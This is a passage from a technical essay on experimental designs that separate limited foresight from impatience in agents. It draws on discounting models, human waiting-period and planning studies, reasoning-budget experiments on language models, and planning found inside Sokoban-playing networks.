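A mildly impatient agent follows the same rule unless the payoff is too far away. With a discount factor of 0.8, it values Y at 5.1 when the payoff comes at step 4 and at 3.3 when it comes at step 6, and in both cases it switches as soon as its search reaches the payoff. At step 7 the value is 2.6, and the agent doesn't switch at any search depth. The experimenter can therefore estimate the discount factor from the delay at which switching stops. An agent that switches for a payoff at step 6 but not at step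 7 must have a discount factor between about 0.79 and 0.82.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, ran part of this experiment. They used a chain like the one in *AIXIjs*, with a reward of 4 available immediately and 1,000 at the end of six steps. Their agent searched with a perfectly accurate model of the environment. They fixed the search horizon at ten steps and varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.4 and below, the agent always took the immediate reward and collected 792 points in 200 steps. At 0.6 and above, it always pursued the larger reward and collected 33,000. At 0.5 its choice varied, probably because the values of the two options were close enough for small search errors to change it.

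The missing half of the experiment would hold the discount factor at 1.0 and vary the horizon. Lamont and colleagues observe that an agent needs a horizon of at least seven steps to detect the large reward. With six steps, even their most patient agent should take the reward of 4 and earn the same total as the impatient agents, 792.

They also recorded the agent's plans. With a particular hyperbolic discount function, the agent planned at every step to take the quick reward once more and then set off for the large one, but it never did. The agent had foreseen the later reward, since it was in the plan, so a deeper search would have added nothing. Where researchers can read an agent's plan, they can check directly whether it foresaw the later reward instead of inferring this from a flat response curve.

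Reinforcement learning researchers often vary the delay between a decision and its result, though usually not to test foresight. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a task in which only the first decision matters and the chain that follows varies in length from 1 to 100. The task is scored over 1,000 episodes of learning and tests, among other abilities, credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a result. To test foresight, an experimenter would have to stop the learning and vary compute at each chain length.

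Noisy forecasts produce no sharp jump, but the number of simulations an agent needs to break even still depends on the delay. By the formula for the switching point, a patient agent choosing between 10 and 20 needs one simulation at a delay of 10, two at a delay of 20 and four at a delay of 40, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the delay. The mixed agent needs about 2 simulations at a delay of 10, 10 at a delay of 20 and 45 at a delay of 25. Beyond a delay of 27, no number is enough. If noise grows in proportion to the delay, a required number of simulations that climbs much faster than the delay therefore suggests some true time preference. If noise grows faster than that, a patient agent's requirement will also climb steeply, although it will never become infinite.

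### Raising the later reward

Raising Y's reward from 10 to 100 changes the impatient agent's choice, but not that of a patient agent whose search stops before reaching Y. If the search has a strict limit and uses no value estimates, this test distinguishes impatience from limited search without changing compute.

Raising the later reward doesn't distinguish noisy foresight from impatience. A strict limit on foresight gives the later reward zero weight, so increasing that reward doesn't change the choice. Noisy foresight gives it a small positive weight, so a large enough later reward can outweigh the immediate one. In the choice between 10 now and 20 later, the noisy forecaster and the impatient agent both give the later reward a weight of 1/3, so they value it at 6.7 and take the 10. When the later reward doubles to 40, both value it at 13.3 and switch.

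The noisy agent may even respond more strongly than the impatient one. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020) extends Gabaix and Laibson's model to an agent that decides how carefully to simulate. Precision takes effort, and larger rewards justify more of it. In this model, α equals 1/(b × |r|) instead of being constant, where r is the reward and b measures how strongly the stakes affect the agent's effort. With b = 0.5, a reward of 20 gives the earlier α of 0.1. A reward of 40 halves α to 0.05, so the weight at a delay of 20 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the agent values the reward at 20 instead of 13.3.

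The data that Gershman and Bhui examined fit this account. In choices by 1,284 people, apparent discounting and randomness were both lower when rewards were larger. In a separate data set of 1,382 people, those who had to justify their choices discounted less and varied less from person to person than those who did not. This difference was smaller when the rewards were large, as one would expect if people already think harder about large sums, because asking for reasons would then add less.

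A language model with a variable reasoning length could behave in the same way. Raising the payoff might lead it to write more before it answers, so the experimenter would be changing the stakes and the compute together. Setting a maximum number of tokens does not fully prevent this, since the model may use more of its allowance when more is at stake. Detecting the change in compute requires counting the tokens the model wrote.

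Monte Carlo tree search falls between a strict depth limit and noise. It has no fixed depth, so a few simulations may reach step 4 by luck. If one of them finds a reward of 100 there, the search will tend to send later simulations the same way. Raising Y might therefore change the agent's choice even if it seldom looks that far ahead, and the change would not show that it had foreseen the smaller reward.

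### The assumption behind every reading

All these readings assume that extra compute changes the agent's forecasts but not its goals, and a rising response curve does not confirm this. Gabaix and Laibson make a similar assumption when they propose using learning to tell poor forecasts from true time preference.

To see why, suppose an agent has perfect foresight but its discount factor rises with compute, from 0.947 when it has enough for one simulation to 0.966 for two and 0.980 for four. At a delay of 20, it values the reward of 20 at 6.7, then 10, then 13.3. These values match the patient forecaster's average estimates, so the agent switches at the same point, even though only its patience has changed.

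Changing the delay would distinguish this agent from the noisy forecaster. At a delay of 40 and the lowest level of compute, the agent would value the reward at 2.2, while the forecaster's average estimate would be 4.0. But an agent whose preference followed the hyperbola 1/(1 + αt/n) would match the forecaster at every delay and level of compute, and with some random error in its choices, it would also reproduce the smooth curve.

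Planners with adjustable discount factors already exist, because a planner with an error-prone model can do better with a lower factor than the one that defines success. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a lower factor leaves fewer courses of action that could come out as best, so the planner has fewer ways to be misled. *POMRL* describes schedules that raise the factor as an agent gains experience across related tasks. In its experiments, the best value was below 0.5 at the start and above 0.7 after more tasks. These planners adjust to data, not compute, but engineers could just as easily make the factor rise with the compute budget. The agent's choices would then look more patient as compute rose, even though its ultimate goal had not changed.

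A single setting can control both search depth and the discount factor. Jiang and colleagues mention that tree-search planners usually derive their horizon from the discount factor, as 1/(1 − γ). A γ of 0.6 then gives a horizon of 2.5 steps, and the agent picks X. A γ of 0.75 gives four steps and values Y at 4.2, so the agent picks Y. Neither change would have been enough alone, because Y is worth only 2.16 at depth four with γ still at 0.6, and the search doesn't reach Y at depth two with γ at 0.75. An experimenter who thought of this setting as "depth" would attribute the switch to foresight, though it also required a change in discounting.

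Language models have no such setting to inspect, and their preferences may not stay fixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that turning reasoning on or off changed the discounting implied by the choices of one model, Qwen3-8B, even though the questions stated every amount and delay, leaving little to forecast.

Items on which the far-sighted answer is the early reward help distinguish better foresight from growing patience. In the earlier example, the later reward is worth 8 but the agent expected 15. The noisy forecaster at first waits for it, then switches to the immediate 10 as compute rises. The agent with perfect foresight and growing patience values the 8 at 2.7 with the least compute and at 7.1 at the level that corresponds to sixteen simulations, so it takes the 10 throughout. A rising discount factor can only make a positive later reward more attractive, so it cannot explain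 an agent that moves toward later rewards when they are large and away from them when they are disappointing. A more complicated change of goals could produce both movements, but only if it favoured later rewards in the same cases where an accurate forecast would.

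## How is such an experiment set up?

Extra deliberation may change more than an agent's forecasts, but control groups can rule out some of the alternative explanations. The best-controlled example is a study of waiting periods in people by Imas and colleagues. They recruited 122 online workers to count the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, at about a minute per table, and let each person divide the work between two one-hour periods. Anyone who did all the work in the first period had 40 tables to count. Postponing work usually increased the total, which reached 60 tables for anyone who left everything to the second period on the steepest of the four schedules. The short-sighted choice was therefore to take free time now and do more work later. Working early did not let anyone leave sooner, because everyone had to stay until both periods ended.

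The four treatments differ only in when people saw the options, when they chose, and when they worked.

| Treatment | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Sees the options, chooses, starts work | Works | Free |
| Waiting Period | Sees the options, then waits | Chooses, starts work | Works |
| Delay Control | Waits without seeing the options | Sees the options, chooses, starts work | Works |
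| Commit | Sees the options, chooses, then waits | Starts work | Works |

Standard models of discounting predict the same choices in the Immediate and Waiting Period treatments, because both groups choose between working now and working an hour later. But people who had waited assigned an average of 35.4 tables to the first work period, compared with 30.4 in the Immediate treatment. They put all the work first in 73% of their choices, compared with 46% for the Immediate group.

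The Delay Control treatment tests whether the idle hour or the later working hours made people more patient. Participants in this group also had an idle first hour and worked in the second and third, but they had nothing specific to think about while they waited. Their choices did not differ significantly from those in the Immediate treatment.

The Commit treatment tests a subtler explanation. People with present bias, an extra preference for whatever is immediate, may plan patiently while all the work is still in the future. The Waiting Period group could have made a patient plan during the hour and then kept to it. The Commit group chose while both work periods were still in the future but had no hour to think. If this explanation were right, the Commit group should have been as patient as the Waiting Period group, but it was significantly less patient. Imas and colleagues write in their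 introduction that commitment recovered 40% of the waiting-period effect, but in their main regression it recovered about a quarter (1.25 extra tables compared with 5.05).

The experiment also included choices in which postponing work had different consequences. On one schedule, postponing work did not add to it, and the effect of waiting was smaller and no longer significant. Another choice was between 40 tables in the first period and 35 in the second. People who had waited were 13% more likely to postpone, which hints that waiting improved their judgement and did not simply make them favour early work, but this difference was not significant either.

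In a laboratory version with 72 people, phones and conversation were banned during the wait, and early work increased by 14%. Right after choosing, participants answered puzzles that test whether people check their first intuition. On the original version of this test, those who had waited scored 2.00 out of 3 and the others scored 1.97. The hour seems to have helped people with the decision they could think about while waiting, without making them more reflective in general.

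The third study took place at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 258 customers received a coupon for one bag of flour. Its value rose by a bag a day, up to five bags. When customers could redeem the coupon at once, 25% took the single bag on the first possible day. When they had to wait a day before the same choice began, only 9% did. This evidence is weaker because customers in the first group were already in the store, while those in the second had to come back. The two groups may also have had different reasons to doubt that the store would honour the coupon later.

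None of the three studies measured how much people thought about their choice while they waited. In the online study, participants reported cooking, reading and watching television. The treatment also had only two levels, waiting or not waiting, so it could not show how choices change as the wait gets longer. With an AI agent, researchers can set many levels of inference-time compute and record the reasoning.

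### Time pressure and planning depth

Other experiments have measured how far ahead people plan when they have more or less time. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) gave 15 people two seconds for each response and another 15 people 0.7 seconds. In each round, a person chose between two pictures, then between two more, and ended in one of four final states, only one of which held a reward. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time and to a different one 30%.

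The unusual transitions show how far ahead people plan. Suppose someone finds the reward in a round where only the second transition was unusual. If they plan both steps, they will change their first choice in the next round, because another route leads to the reward more reliably. But if they plan one step and then rely on learned values, they will make the same first choice again.

People with two seconds planned two steps ahead more than people with 0.7 seconds did. After rewarded rounds, the 0.7-second group relied more on one step of planning plus learned values, but after unrewarded rounds the groups did not differ significantly in this respect. No reward lay within one step, so people who planned one step and ignored everything beyond it would have had no preference between the first two pictures. Time pressure shortened people's search, but their learned values still gave them some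 information about what came later.

Deeper planning doesn't always produce better results. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues had 30 people play four-in-a-row against a computer with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The limit varied at random between games, so the researchers could compare each person's play across time limits. They inferred planning depth by fitting a search model to the moves. Depth rose with the time available, but playing strength did not. According to the fitted model, players also overlooked more features of the board at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper. The results of the games alone would not have revealed the change in planning.

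A time limit also does not control how people use the time. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people judged how fair unfamiliar board games were before playing them. A model that simulates about six games, looking only one move ahead at each turn, explained 81% of the variance in these judgements, while a model that searches about five moves deep explained 65%. Someone with more time could therefore run more simulations without looking further ahead in any of them.

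People also adjust their planning to the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes problems that require a minimum planning depth of one to eight steps. At every level, people's first plans best matched those of a simulated planner with exactly the required depth. A shallow plan on an easy problem is therefore poor evidence of a short planning horizon. To find the limit, an experimenter has to vary how much foresight the problems require.

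### A design for language models

A dose-response design sets a treatment, here compute, at several levels and measures the outcome at each. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one in *Entertain, then Cancel* to study how language models interpret everyday words. Most people who hear "Some boys play" conclude that not all of the boys do, although the sentence would, strictly speaking, still be true if they all played. Both readings are defensible, so the study measures which one a model chooses, not whether the model is right. A test of foresight similarly measures a choice between an earlier and a later reward.

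Kou and colleagues kept each model's weights and sampling settings fixed. They ran Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, with reasoning capped at several budgets from 64 to 2,048 tokens, and with reasoning that ended naturally. Changing the cap changes only the number of reasoning tokens, but switching reasoning on or off also changes the template around the question. In some models, changing the effort setting also changes the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. They therefore base their dose-response claims on the caps and call comparisons between on/off or effort settings "mode contrasts".

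The results for Qwen3-8B show why the distinction matters. Compared with no reasoning, natural reasoning lowered the share of everyday readings of "some" by 28 percentage points. With a cap of 128 tokens, however, the share rose by 37 points. At 512 tokens it was 5 points above the starting level, and at 1,024 it was 22 points below. An experiment that only switched reasoning on and off would have found a simple decline. (Most of the paper's headline results, which cover 40 open models, are comparisons of this simpler kind.)

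The wording used to end the reasoning may also affect the answer. Qwen3's stop phrase mentions "the limited time by the user", so Kou and colleagues repeated the test with only the marker that closes the reasoning. They found nearly the same decline at 1,024 tokens, 24 points instead of 22. The phrase would be a bigger problem in a test of patience, because it might encourage a quick choice and would appear only when the cap cut the reasoning short. It could therefore produce a rising response curve by itself.

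A test of foresight can follow the same plan with a few additions. The experimenter keeps the weights, prompt and sampling settings fixed and uses at least four or five compute levels spaced on a log scale, such as 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. The levels rise by equal ratios because another 200 tokens probably matters much more after 64 than after 16,000. The experimenter then tests every combination of compute level, payoff delay and payoff size. Varying delay and size helps separate a limited search from impatience, as the predicted curves show. Each combination, or cell, needs many samples because the outcome is a share. With 100 samples, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

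### Ways of setting the compute

Asking a model to keep to a token budget gives poor control over how much compute it uses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on maths problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024, so a fourfold increase in the requested budget raised compute only 1.7-fold. A flat response curve from such an experiment might only mean that the model's compute barely changed.

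Effort settings usually produce larger differences, but they can also change an agent's strategy, as Sun and colleagues found in software tasks. Kou and colleagues include effort levels only if a model reasons for longer at each higher level. This check confirms that the settings change the amount of reasoning, but the experiment still compares modes that may also differ in strategy.

A token cap sets an exact upper limit, but it can cut a model off before it answers. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a plain 512-token cap cut off every response that Qwen3-14B gave on a task about letters. Ending the reasoning after 512 tokens and then allowing up to 1,500 more for the answer greatly reduced the problem. But this also raised the total allowance to 2,012 tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ending the reasoning.

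*ThinkBit* (2026) shows how unfinished answers can mislead. It compared compressed versions of a small Qwen3 model on maths problems. With up to 32,000 tokens and no forced answer, one version scored 39.0% and another 27.8%. When the researchers stopped the reasoning at 16,000 tokens and required an answer, the two scored 41.0% and 41.4%. The apparent difference in ability came from how often each version finished. When testing choices between an earlier and a later reward, researchers should likewise require an answer at every budget. They should also report any invalid answers separately, because these will tend to be most common at the lowest budgets.

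*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) controls compute more tightly, in a task where models choose bids in an auction. It makes each model write exactly 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 768 tokens, then takes the option letter the model rates most probable, which guarantees a valid answer. The models always write the most likely next token, so each shorter text is the beginning of the longer ones, and researchers can follow a single line of reasoning as it grows. Each model faces every scenario with the options in three different orders, making 648 decisions at each budget. A separate run lets the models stop on their own, to show how they behave in normal use.

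A cap on reasoning length has no effect once it exceeds what the model would have written anyway. To make the model reason for longer, researchers use forced continuation. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the program adds the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop, and the model continues.

The number of samples and the search depth are easier to set exactly. Extra samples do not make any one line of reasoning longer, so they are more useful as a control than as the main treatment. Search depth is the most direct treatment for an agent that has a depth setting, but a deeper search also examines far more situations. A search of depth two and breadth 25 has 625 leaves, as many as one of depth four and breadth five. If enough actions are available, comparing these two searches shows whether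 depth matters when the number of leaves is the same.

### Forced and freely chosen reasoning

Forcing a model to keep reasoning may not have the same effect as letting it reason longer unprompted. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forced continuation raised the average length of reasoning from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while accuracy steadily fell. The paper attributes this to the prompt to continue, which encourages models to second-guess themselves, so they often replace useful partial work instead of extending it. If an agent's choice changed after such a prompt, the prompt could have made it second-guess its first answer without looking any further ahead.

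Forced continuation can also help simply by breaking a model out of a loop. *SkillFactory* (2025) found that part of the benefit came from interrupting models that were repeating the same thought.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) offers some evidence that forced and natural reasoning are alike. One model, R1-32B, was 54.2% accurate when it naturally wrote 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 53.8% accurate when researchers forced it to that length. At 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, the figures were 47.3% and 48.2%, respectively. But a model tends to write more when a problem is hard, while researchers can force a long answer to an easy one, so the comparison is convincing only to the extent that both groups contain similar problems. Similar accuracy also does not show that the reasoning was of the same kind.

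Sorting responses by the length the model chose would avoid forcing, but length can then reflect how much the model was struggling. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy in Qwen3-4B's ordinary responses, because the model was struggling more often in the longer ones. When the researchers compared responses that followed the same plan, length made almost no difference to accuracy in most reasoning models. In the DeepSeek models, where longer responses did somewhat better, the successful ones included more checks of results.

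The safest approach is to assign token caps at random, mostly below the length at which the model naturally stops, and to treat forced continuation as a separate condition. The main analysis should use the assigned cap. Kou and colleagues instead use the number of tokens the model actually wrote, which describes the treatment more accurately but is affected by each item's difficulty. Reporting both analyses would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

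### Checking what the extra compute did

For a search program, the experimenter can record how deep the search went. For a language model, the experimenter can instead record the furthest future step whose consequences appear in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues' method of turning reasoning into a search tree can do this, but their results show that a consequence in the text may not influence the model's choice.

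To test whether a model's reasoning influences its answer, Kou and colleagues cut the completed reasoning at successive points and ask for an answer at each one. In a test of foresight, the choice should change soon after the model first works out the later payoff in its reasoning. If it changes earlier or much later, something else is probably responsible. Searching the reasoning for telling words is less reliable. Words such as "technically" preceded the change in only 20.6% of the cases where Qwen3-8B switched to a literal reading, and they appeared in 39.1% of those where it didn't switch.

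Cutting the text can also make some of the data unusable. For Qwen3.5-9B, Kou and colleagues had to discard 1,163 of 1,800 pieces of reasoning because at least one cut produced an invalid answer, and the remaining 637 may not be typical.

Researchers can also measure the model's forecasts directly by asking another copy of the model to predict the total reward from each option. The copy should have the same compute but should not have to choose, so that the question cannot affect the choice. If limited foresight explains the early choices, the forecasts should improve over the same range of compute in which the choices change.

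### Controls for other explanations

A model might respond to the amount of text rather than the reasoning in it. One control adds irrelevant text of the same length, but that text can have its own effect, which researchers have to measure. Kou and colleagues placed 2,048 words of unrelated text before their questions, with reasoning switched off. The share of everyday readings fell from 22.6% to 14.2% in Qwen3-8B and rose from 14.5% to 20.9% in Qwen3-14B.

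Sentences of equal length but different content give a more precise control. Kou and colleagues began the model's reasoning with a 26-token sentence, then let it continue. In Qwen3-32B, a sentence about what the speaker meant raised the share of everyday readings from 15.4% to 29.5%. Equally long sentences about careful thinking and strict logic lowered it to 10.3% and 9.0%. A test of foresight could compare a sentence about working out later consequences with one about checking spelling.

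Repeated sampling is another way to control for the total number of tokens. Sixteen responses of 64 tokens use as many tokens as one response of 1,024. If most of the short responses choose the early reward, a majority vote among them will choose it even more consistently. If the long response chose the later reward instead, the shift would have to come from continued reasoning and not from the number of tokens alone.

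The most informative control gives one group of copies a correct forecast of what reward each option will bring and when. If poor foresight was the problem, these copies should choose the later reward even with the least compute, and their choices should barely change as compute increases. If they still choose the early reward, they probably care less about the later one, provided that they believe the forecast. If they become more patient as compute increases, the extra compute must be doing something other than improving the forecast. Researchers can examine this possibility directly with choices whose rewards are stated outright. The forecast should describe both options in neutral language, because stating only the later reward would hint at the answer the experimenter wants.

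A flat curve in this group can be misleading, though. If every copy already chooses the later reward, the share cannot rise, even if more compute makes the agent more patient. Some items should therefore have rewards close enough in value that the copies with the forecast still split between them.

The experiment also needs two other kinds of item. In the first, both rewards arrive immediately, so if a model does better on these items with more compute, it must be gaining something besides foresight, perhaps better reading of the instructions. In the second, the early reward is the far-sighted choice.

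Varying the order and wording of the options also matters. With more reasoning, the model Magistral-Small seemed to choose everyday readings more often. But when Kou and colleagues reworded the question so that "No" was the everyday answer, the share of everyday readings fell by 53 percentage points, because the model had mostly become more likely to say "Yes".

### Choosing items and planning the analysis

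Items of medium difficulty are the most useful. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of reasoning mattered mainly on questions that a model could solve some of the time, and made little difference on those it nearly always solved or nearly always failed. A pilot study can identify items for which the model's forecasts are sometimes right at moderate compute. The main experiment should use new samples, since items chosen for an unusual pilot result tend to give less unusual results when tested again.

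Sampling a few items many times cannot replace using a variety of items. Kou and colleagues estimated the effect of reasoning on "some" in Qwen3-8B, and their 95% interval ran from −41 to −17 percentage points with a few dozen items and from −42 to −33 with 300. The analysis also has to treat responses to the same item as related, or the results will look more certain than they are.

Pre-registration means recording the predictions and the analysis before seeing the results. A suitable logistic regression, which models the log-odds of choosing the later reward, would be

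log-odds = a + b × log₂(1 + B) + c × F + d × F × log₂(1 + B) + terms for delay and size,

where B is the assigned token cap and F is 1 for copies that receive the correct forecast and 0 for the others. The coefficient b measures how strongly compute affects the choices of copies without the forecast, and b + d measures the same for copies with it. On items where the later reward is better, limited foresight predicts a positive b and a b + d close to zero. Items where the early reward is better need their own coefficients, because on those b should be negative if the agent at first overestimates the later reward.

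This regression assumes a steady trend, which would have been wrong for Qwen3-8B, whose everyday readings first rose and then fell. The plan should therefore also compare each pair of neighbouring compute levels separately.

To conclude that the agent is impatient, researchers need evidence that compute has no effect, and a non-significant result is not enough. Kou and colleagues decided in advance to count an effect as absent only if they could show it was within 3 percentage points of zero. On one group of items, the effect met this standard for only 2 of 42 models. They also used half of their items to settle the prompts and the other half for the results, and reported the predictions that failed.

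### Why use one model at several budgets?

Comparing a model that reasons briefly with another that reasons at length does not isolate the effect of compute, because the two models also differ in training, which can change both foresight and preferences. Even within the Qwen3 family, the developers trained the smaller models to imitate larger ones and gave the 32-billion-parameter model further reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues point out that this mixes the effect of size with that of training.

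Training can also change the choices a model makes without reasoning. In the OLMo-3 family, the original model gave "some" its everyday reading 75.6% of the time without deliberation. After training on examples of written reasoning, it did so 39.7% of the time, still without deliberation. A researcher who compared the original model with the trained model while the trained model was reasoning would mistake this effect of training for an effect of compute.

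The relationship between response length and accuracy varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's responses to maths problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in a group of below-average length and was 44.4% in the longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking reached 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its best. A long response therefore suggests that DeepSeek-R1 is struggling, but is little evidence that the Qwen model is. Researchers can still study several models if they estimate a separate response curve for each and compare the curves.

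### A design for one trap item

A trap item is a decision in which the action that looks best now leads to a worse total outcome. The choice between X and Y becomes a trap item if the agent has to work out Y's payoff from a set of rules. For example, the agent has an object called a "dax", which it can sell now for 3 points or put in a box. Under the rules, which are listed in random order, a boxed dax turns into a "wug" at the next step, a wug into a "fep", and a fep into a "tob", which sells for 10 points. The invented names prevent the agent from relying on what it knows about real investments. The experimenter can change the delay by adding or removing objects in the chain, and the payoff by changing the price of the last object.

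The design below has 135 cells and needs 13,500 decisions. Its results would apply only to this item, so a full study would repeat it with several dozen other items.

| Part of the design | Setting |
|---|---|
| Held fixed | Weights, rules, sampling settings; no tools |
| Compute | Caps of 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 reasoning tokens, with a separate allowance for the answer |
| Later payoff arrives | At step 2, 4 or 8 |
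| Later payoff | 2 (selling now is better), 4 (a close call) or 10 (waiting is clearly better) |
| Groups | Rules only; rules and a correct forecast; rules and equally long irrelevant text |
| Samples | 100 per cell, with the options in random order |
| Checks | Tokens written, latest step mentioned, invalid answers, forecasts from separate copies |
| Cost control | Majority vote of sixteen 64-token responses against one response capped at 1,024 |
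| Main outcome | Share of responses that put the dax in the box |
| Evidence of limited foresight | When the payoff is 10, the share rises with compute in the groups without the forecast and is high throughout in the group with it; when the payoff is 2, the share does not rise |
| Evidence of impatience | When the payoff is 10, the share stays low at every cap, even though the separate copies forecast the payoff correctly |

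## Does deeper search make game-playing agents choose for the longer term?

The puzzle game Sokoban naturally contains many trap items. The player pushes boxes around a grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on levels with four boxes. The network earned 1 point for placing a box on a target, lost 1 for removing it, earned 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 for every step. A tempting mistake is to push a box onto a target for the immediate point when that blocks another box's path.

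The network's designers gave it neither a search program nor a model of the game. It is recurrent, carrying an internal state from one step to the next, so it can keep working on a position it sees again. To give it more inference-time compute, the researchers showed it the opening position several times and discarded the moves it proposed. They call these repetitions thinking steps. The weights, level and rewards stay the same, so only the amount of computation changes.

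### Placing the first box later

On levels of medium difficulty, six thinking steps before the first move raised the network's success rate by 4.7 percentage points, from about 77% to 81%. This gain is the difference between the 6.9% of levels the network solved only with the thinking steps and the 2.2% it solved only without them. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the success rate fell slightly. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions.

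The network might have succeeded more often because it made fewer mistakes of every kind, rather than because it chose for the longer term. But Taufeeque and colleagues also recorded when each box reached its target. On the levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it placed its first box about four steps too early without them. In one level, the network without thinking steps first pushed a box one square to the right, then pushed a second box to its target, which cut off a third. With six thinking steps, it moved the second box first, which left room for the others.

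The training discount factor of 0.97 does not explain the early push. A finish 30 steps away is worth 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4 points. By a rough calculation, delaying the whole solution by four steps loses about 1 point, while spoiling the level loses at least those 4 points. A network that predicted both outcomes and assigned them the same values as in training would wait.

The four-step figure has a weakness. It covers only levels where thinking turned a failure into a success, and leaves out those where the opposite happened. Better evidence comes from a smaller version of the network, measured on all the levels it solved. With thinking steps, it placed the first three boxes later and the fourth one sooner.

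Solutions to the same level differ in total reward only through the number of steps they take. With six thinking steps, the main network found a shorter solution on 19.0% of levels and a longer one on 5.3%. Thinking therefore did not just make the network slower, since a general habit of delay would have lengthened more solutions than it shortened.

### The plan inside the network

To test whether the network's foresight had improved, the researchers looked for a plan in its internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple formula that reads this activity and predicts which way a box will next move off each square. The probe predicted about 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. During the thinking steps, the plan grew longer and matched the network's later moves more closely, so it improved over the same range of compute in which the network's choices changed. However, the probe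 reads intended moves, not expected rewards, so it measures the network's forecasts only indirectly.

The plan also affects what the network does. When the researchers altered the network's activity so that the probe would read a different direction, the box went the new way in 49% of cases. In many of the failures, the new push would have ruined the level. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate was 82.5%.

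Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found similar plans in a Sokoban network of the same design, and could steer the network by changing them. In one level, the network first planned a route for a box that looked promising but was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra compute. That timing suggests extra compute helps because it improves the plan, although many abilities improve together early in training.

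A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains why more time produces a longer plan by tracing how the network's weights build it. The network goes through three rounds of computation per step, and each round extends the plan by a few squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few moves. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

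The strength of these signals does not depend on the length of the route. The network takes whichever route connects a box to a target first, and shorter routes usually connect sooner. The part of the network that selects the route does not represent delay, which the researchers confirmed by making the network take the longer of two paths. The network's choices alone might suggest that it dislikes delay, but this apparent preference, like as-if discounting, comes from the way the network computes.

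The same mechanism can also produce a flat response curve in an agent that isn't impatient. The network solved zigzag mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend the plan by 1.2, it solved mazes of up to 25 by 25. The signal had apparently been too weak to persist over such a long path, so extra thinking steps didn't help.

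### Pacing

At the start of some levels, the network walks in a loop without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Each step loses the network 0.1 points but gives it more time to compute.

The loops occur when the plan is poor. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score for predicting later moves (100% when every prediction is right) was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without one. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them. Six thinking steps before the first move removed about three-quarters of the early loops. When a loop was replaced with the same number of thinking steps, the network then followed its original path for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels.

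They also retrained the network with an extra action, doing nothing, which carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. They call the reduction a bonus, although waiting was always penalized. As the penalty for waiting shrank, the network stood still more often, but the total number of steps it spent looping or standing still stayed about the same. It had replaced walking in circles with waiting, so most of the loops were probably not accidents. However, this experiment compares separately trained networks, so it shows what training encourages, not how compute changes a fixed agent's choices.

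Pacing is a longer-term choice, because the network uses extra moves now and gets a better result later. But it doesn't have to predict that benefit. Training could have reinforced looping on difficult boards just because levels that began that way ended well.

Pacing also makes thinking time harder to measure. A network given no thinking steps can still get some by pacing, so the two conditions actually differ by fewer than six steps of compute. The gain of 4.7 points may therefore understate how much the network depends on deliberation.

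### MuZero and search during training

MuZero, a game-playing system that searches with a learned model, depends much less on computation when choosing an action. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a small board, and the control of simulated bodies, in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). MuZero uses search in two ways. During training, the network learns from search results which actions to prefer, and at test time search selects the actions directly. The researchers varied the two uses separately.

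Each version was scored from 0, for an untrained network, to 100, for the full system. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search at test time had a median score of 46.7. One that searched fully in training but not at test time reached 90.3. In separate runs, with budgets of up to 625 simulations per move, the full system beat versions without search at test time by only 7.4 points.

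The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing a two-jointed pendulum upright. Search at test time made a large difference in both. In the runs with up to 625 simulations, more simulations helped slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban and lowered scores in a simplified Pac-Man. Those runs did not include Go, but Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that MuZero plays Go better with more search.

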